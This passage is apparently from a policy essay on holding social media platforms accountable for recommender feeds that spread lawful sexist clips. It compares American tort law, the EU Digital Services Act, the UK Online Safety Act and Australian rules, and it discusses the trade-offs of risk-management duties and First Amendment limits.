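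In January 2026, after gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach, the Australian government set up a royal commission on antisemitism and social cohesion under Virginia Bell, a former High Court judge. Its task includes examining what drives antisemitism, and the government asked for a final report by 14 December 2026. A royal commission can compel people to give evidence and can recommend new laws, but it can't hold a platform liable.

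### Liability after harm and duties to manage risk

| Rules | What has to be shown | Lawful sexist clips in adults' feeds | Lawful sexist clips in children's feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American injury law | An injury, a wrong and proximate cause | Almost out of reach | Almost out of reach, though addictive design may be actionable |
| EU Digital Services Act | Failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Within reach on the largest platforms | Within reach |
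| UK Online Safety Act | Failure to meet a safety duty | Optional tools only | Within reach if abusive or hateful |
| Ofcom's voluntary guidance | Nothing, as it isn't enforceable | Advice to diversify | Advice to diversify |
| Australia's expectations on recommenders | Failure to report when asked | Reporting only | Reporting only |

Duties to manage risk suit this problem better, mainly because they don't require proof that a feed caused a particular harm. The Charleston and Buffalo plaintiffs had to connect a feed to one man's crime. Under the EU's rules, the Commission can ask whether the company looked for foreseeable effects and responded sensibly to what it found. It doesn't have to show that a particular rant made Daniel think worse of women. A company can also meet such a duty by changing how it ranks clips in general, without anyone ruling on each one.

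These duties also have drawbacks. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is a vague phrase, and a government could use it to press platforms into hiding its critics. A company that fears a fine may demote feminist arguments along with misogynist ones because both attract abuse. Any fine goes to the public budget, so the referee gets nothing from it.

American legislatures are less free to copy the European approach, because the First Amendment limits laws that require platforms to suppress lawful speech. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of a Texas requirement that platforms monitor and filter certain content. A law requiring a company to measure whether its ranking increases abuse, without dictating what it shows, might be more likely to survive a court challenge, although companies could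 object that compulsory reports are also compelled speech.
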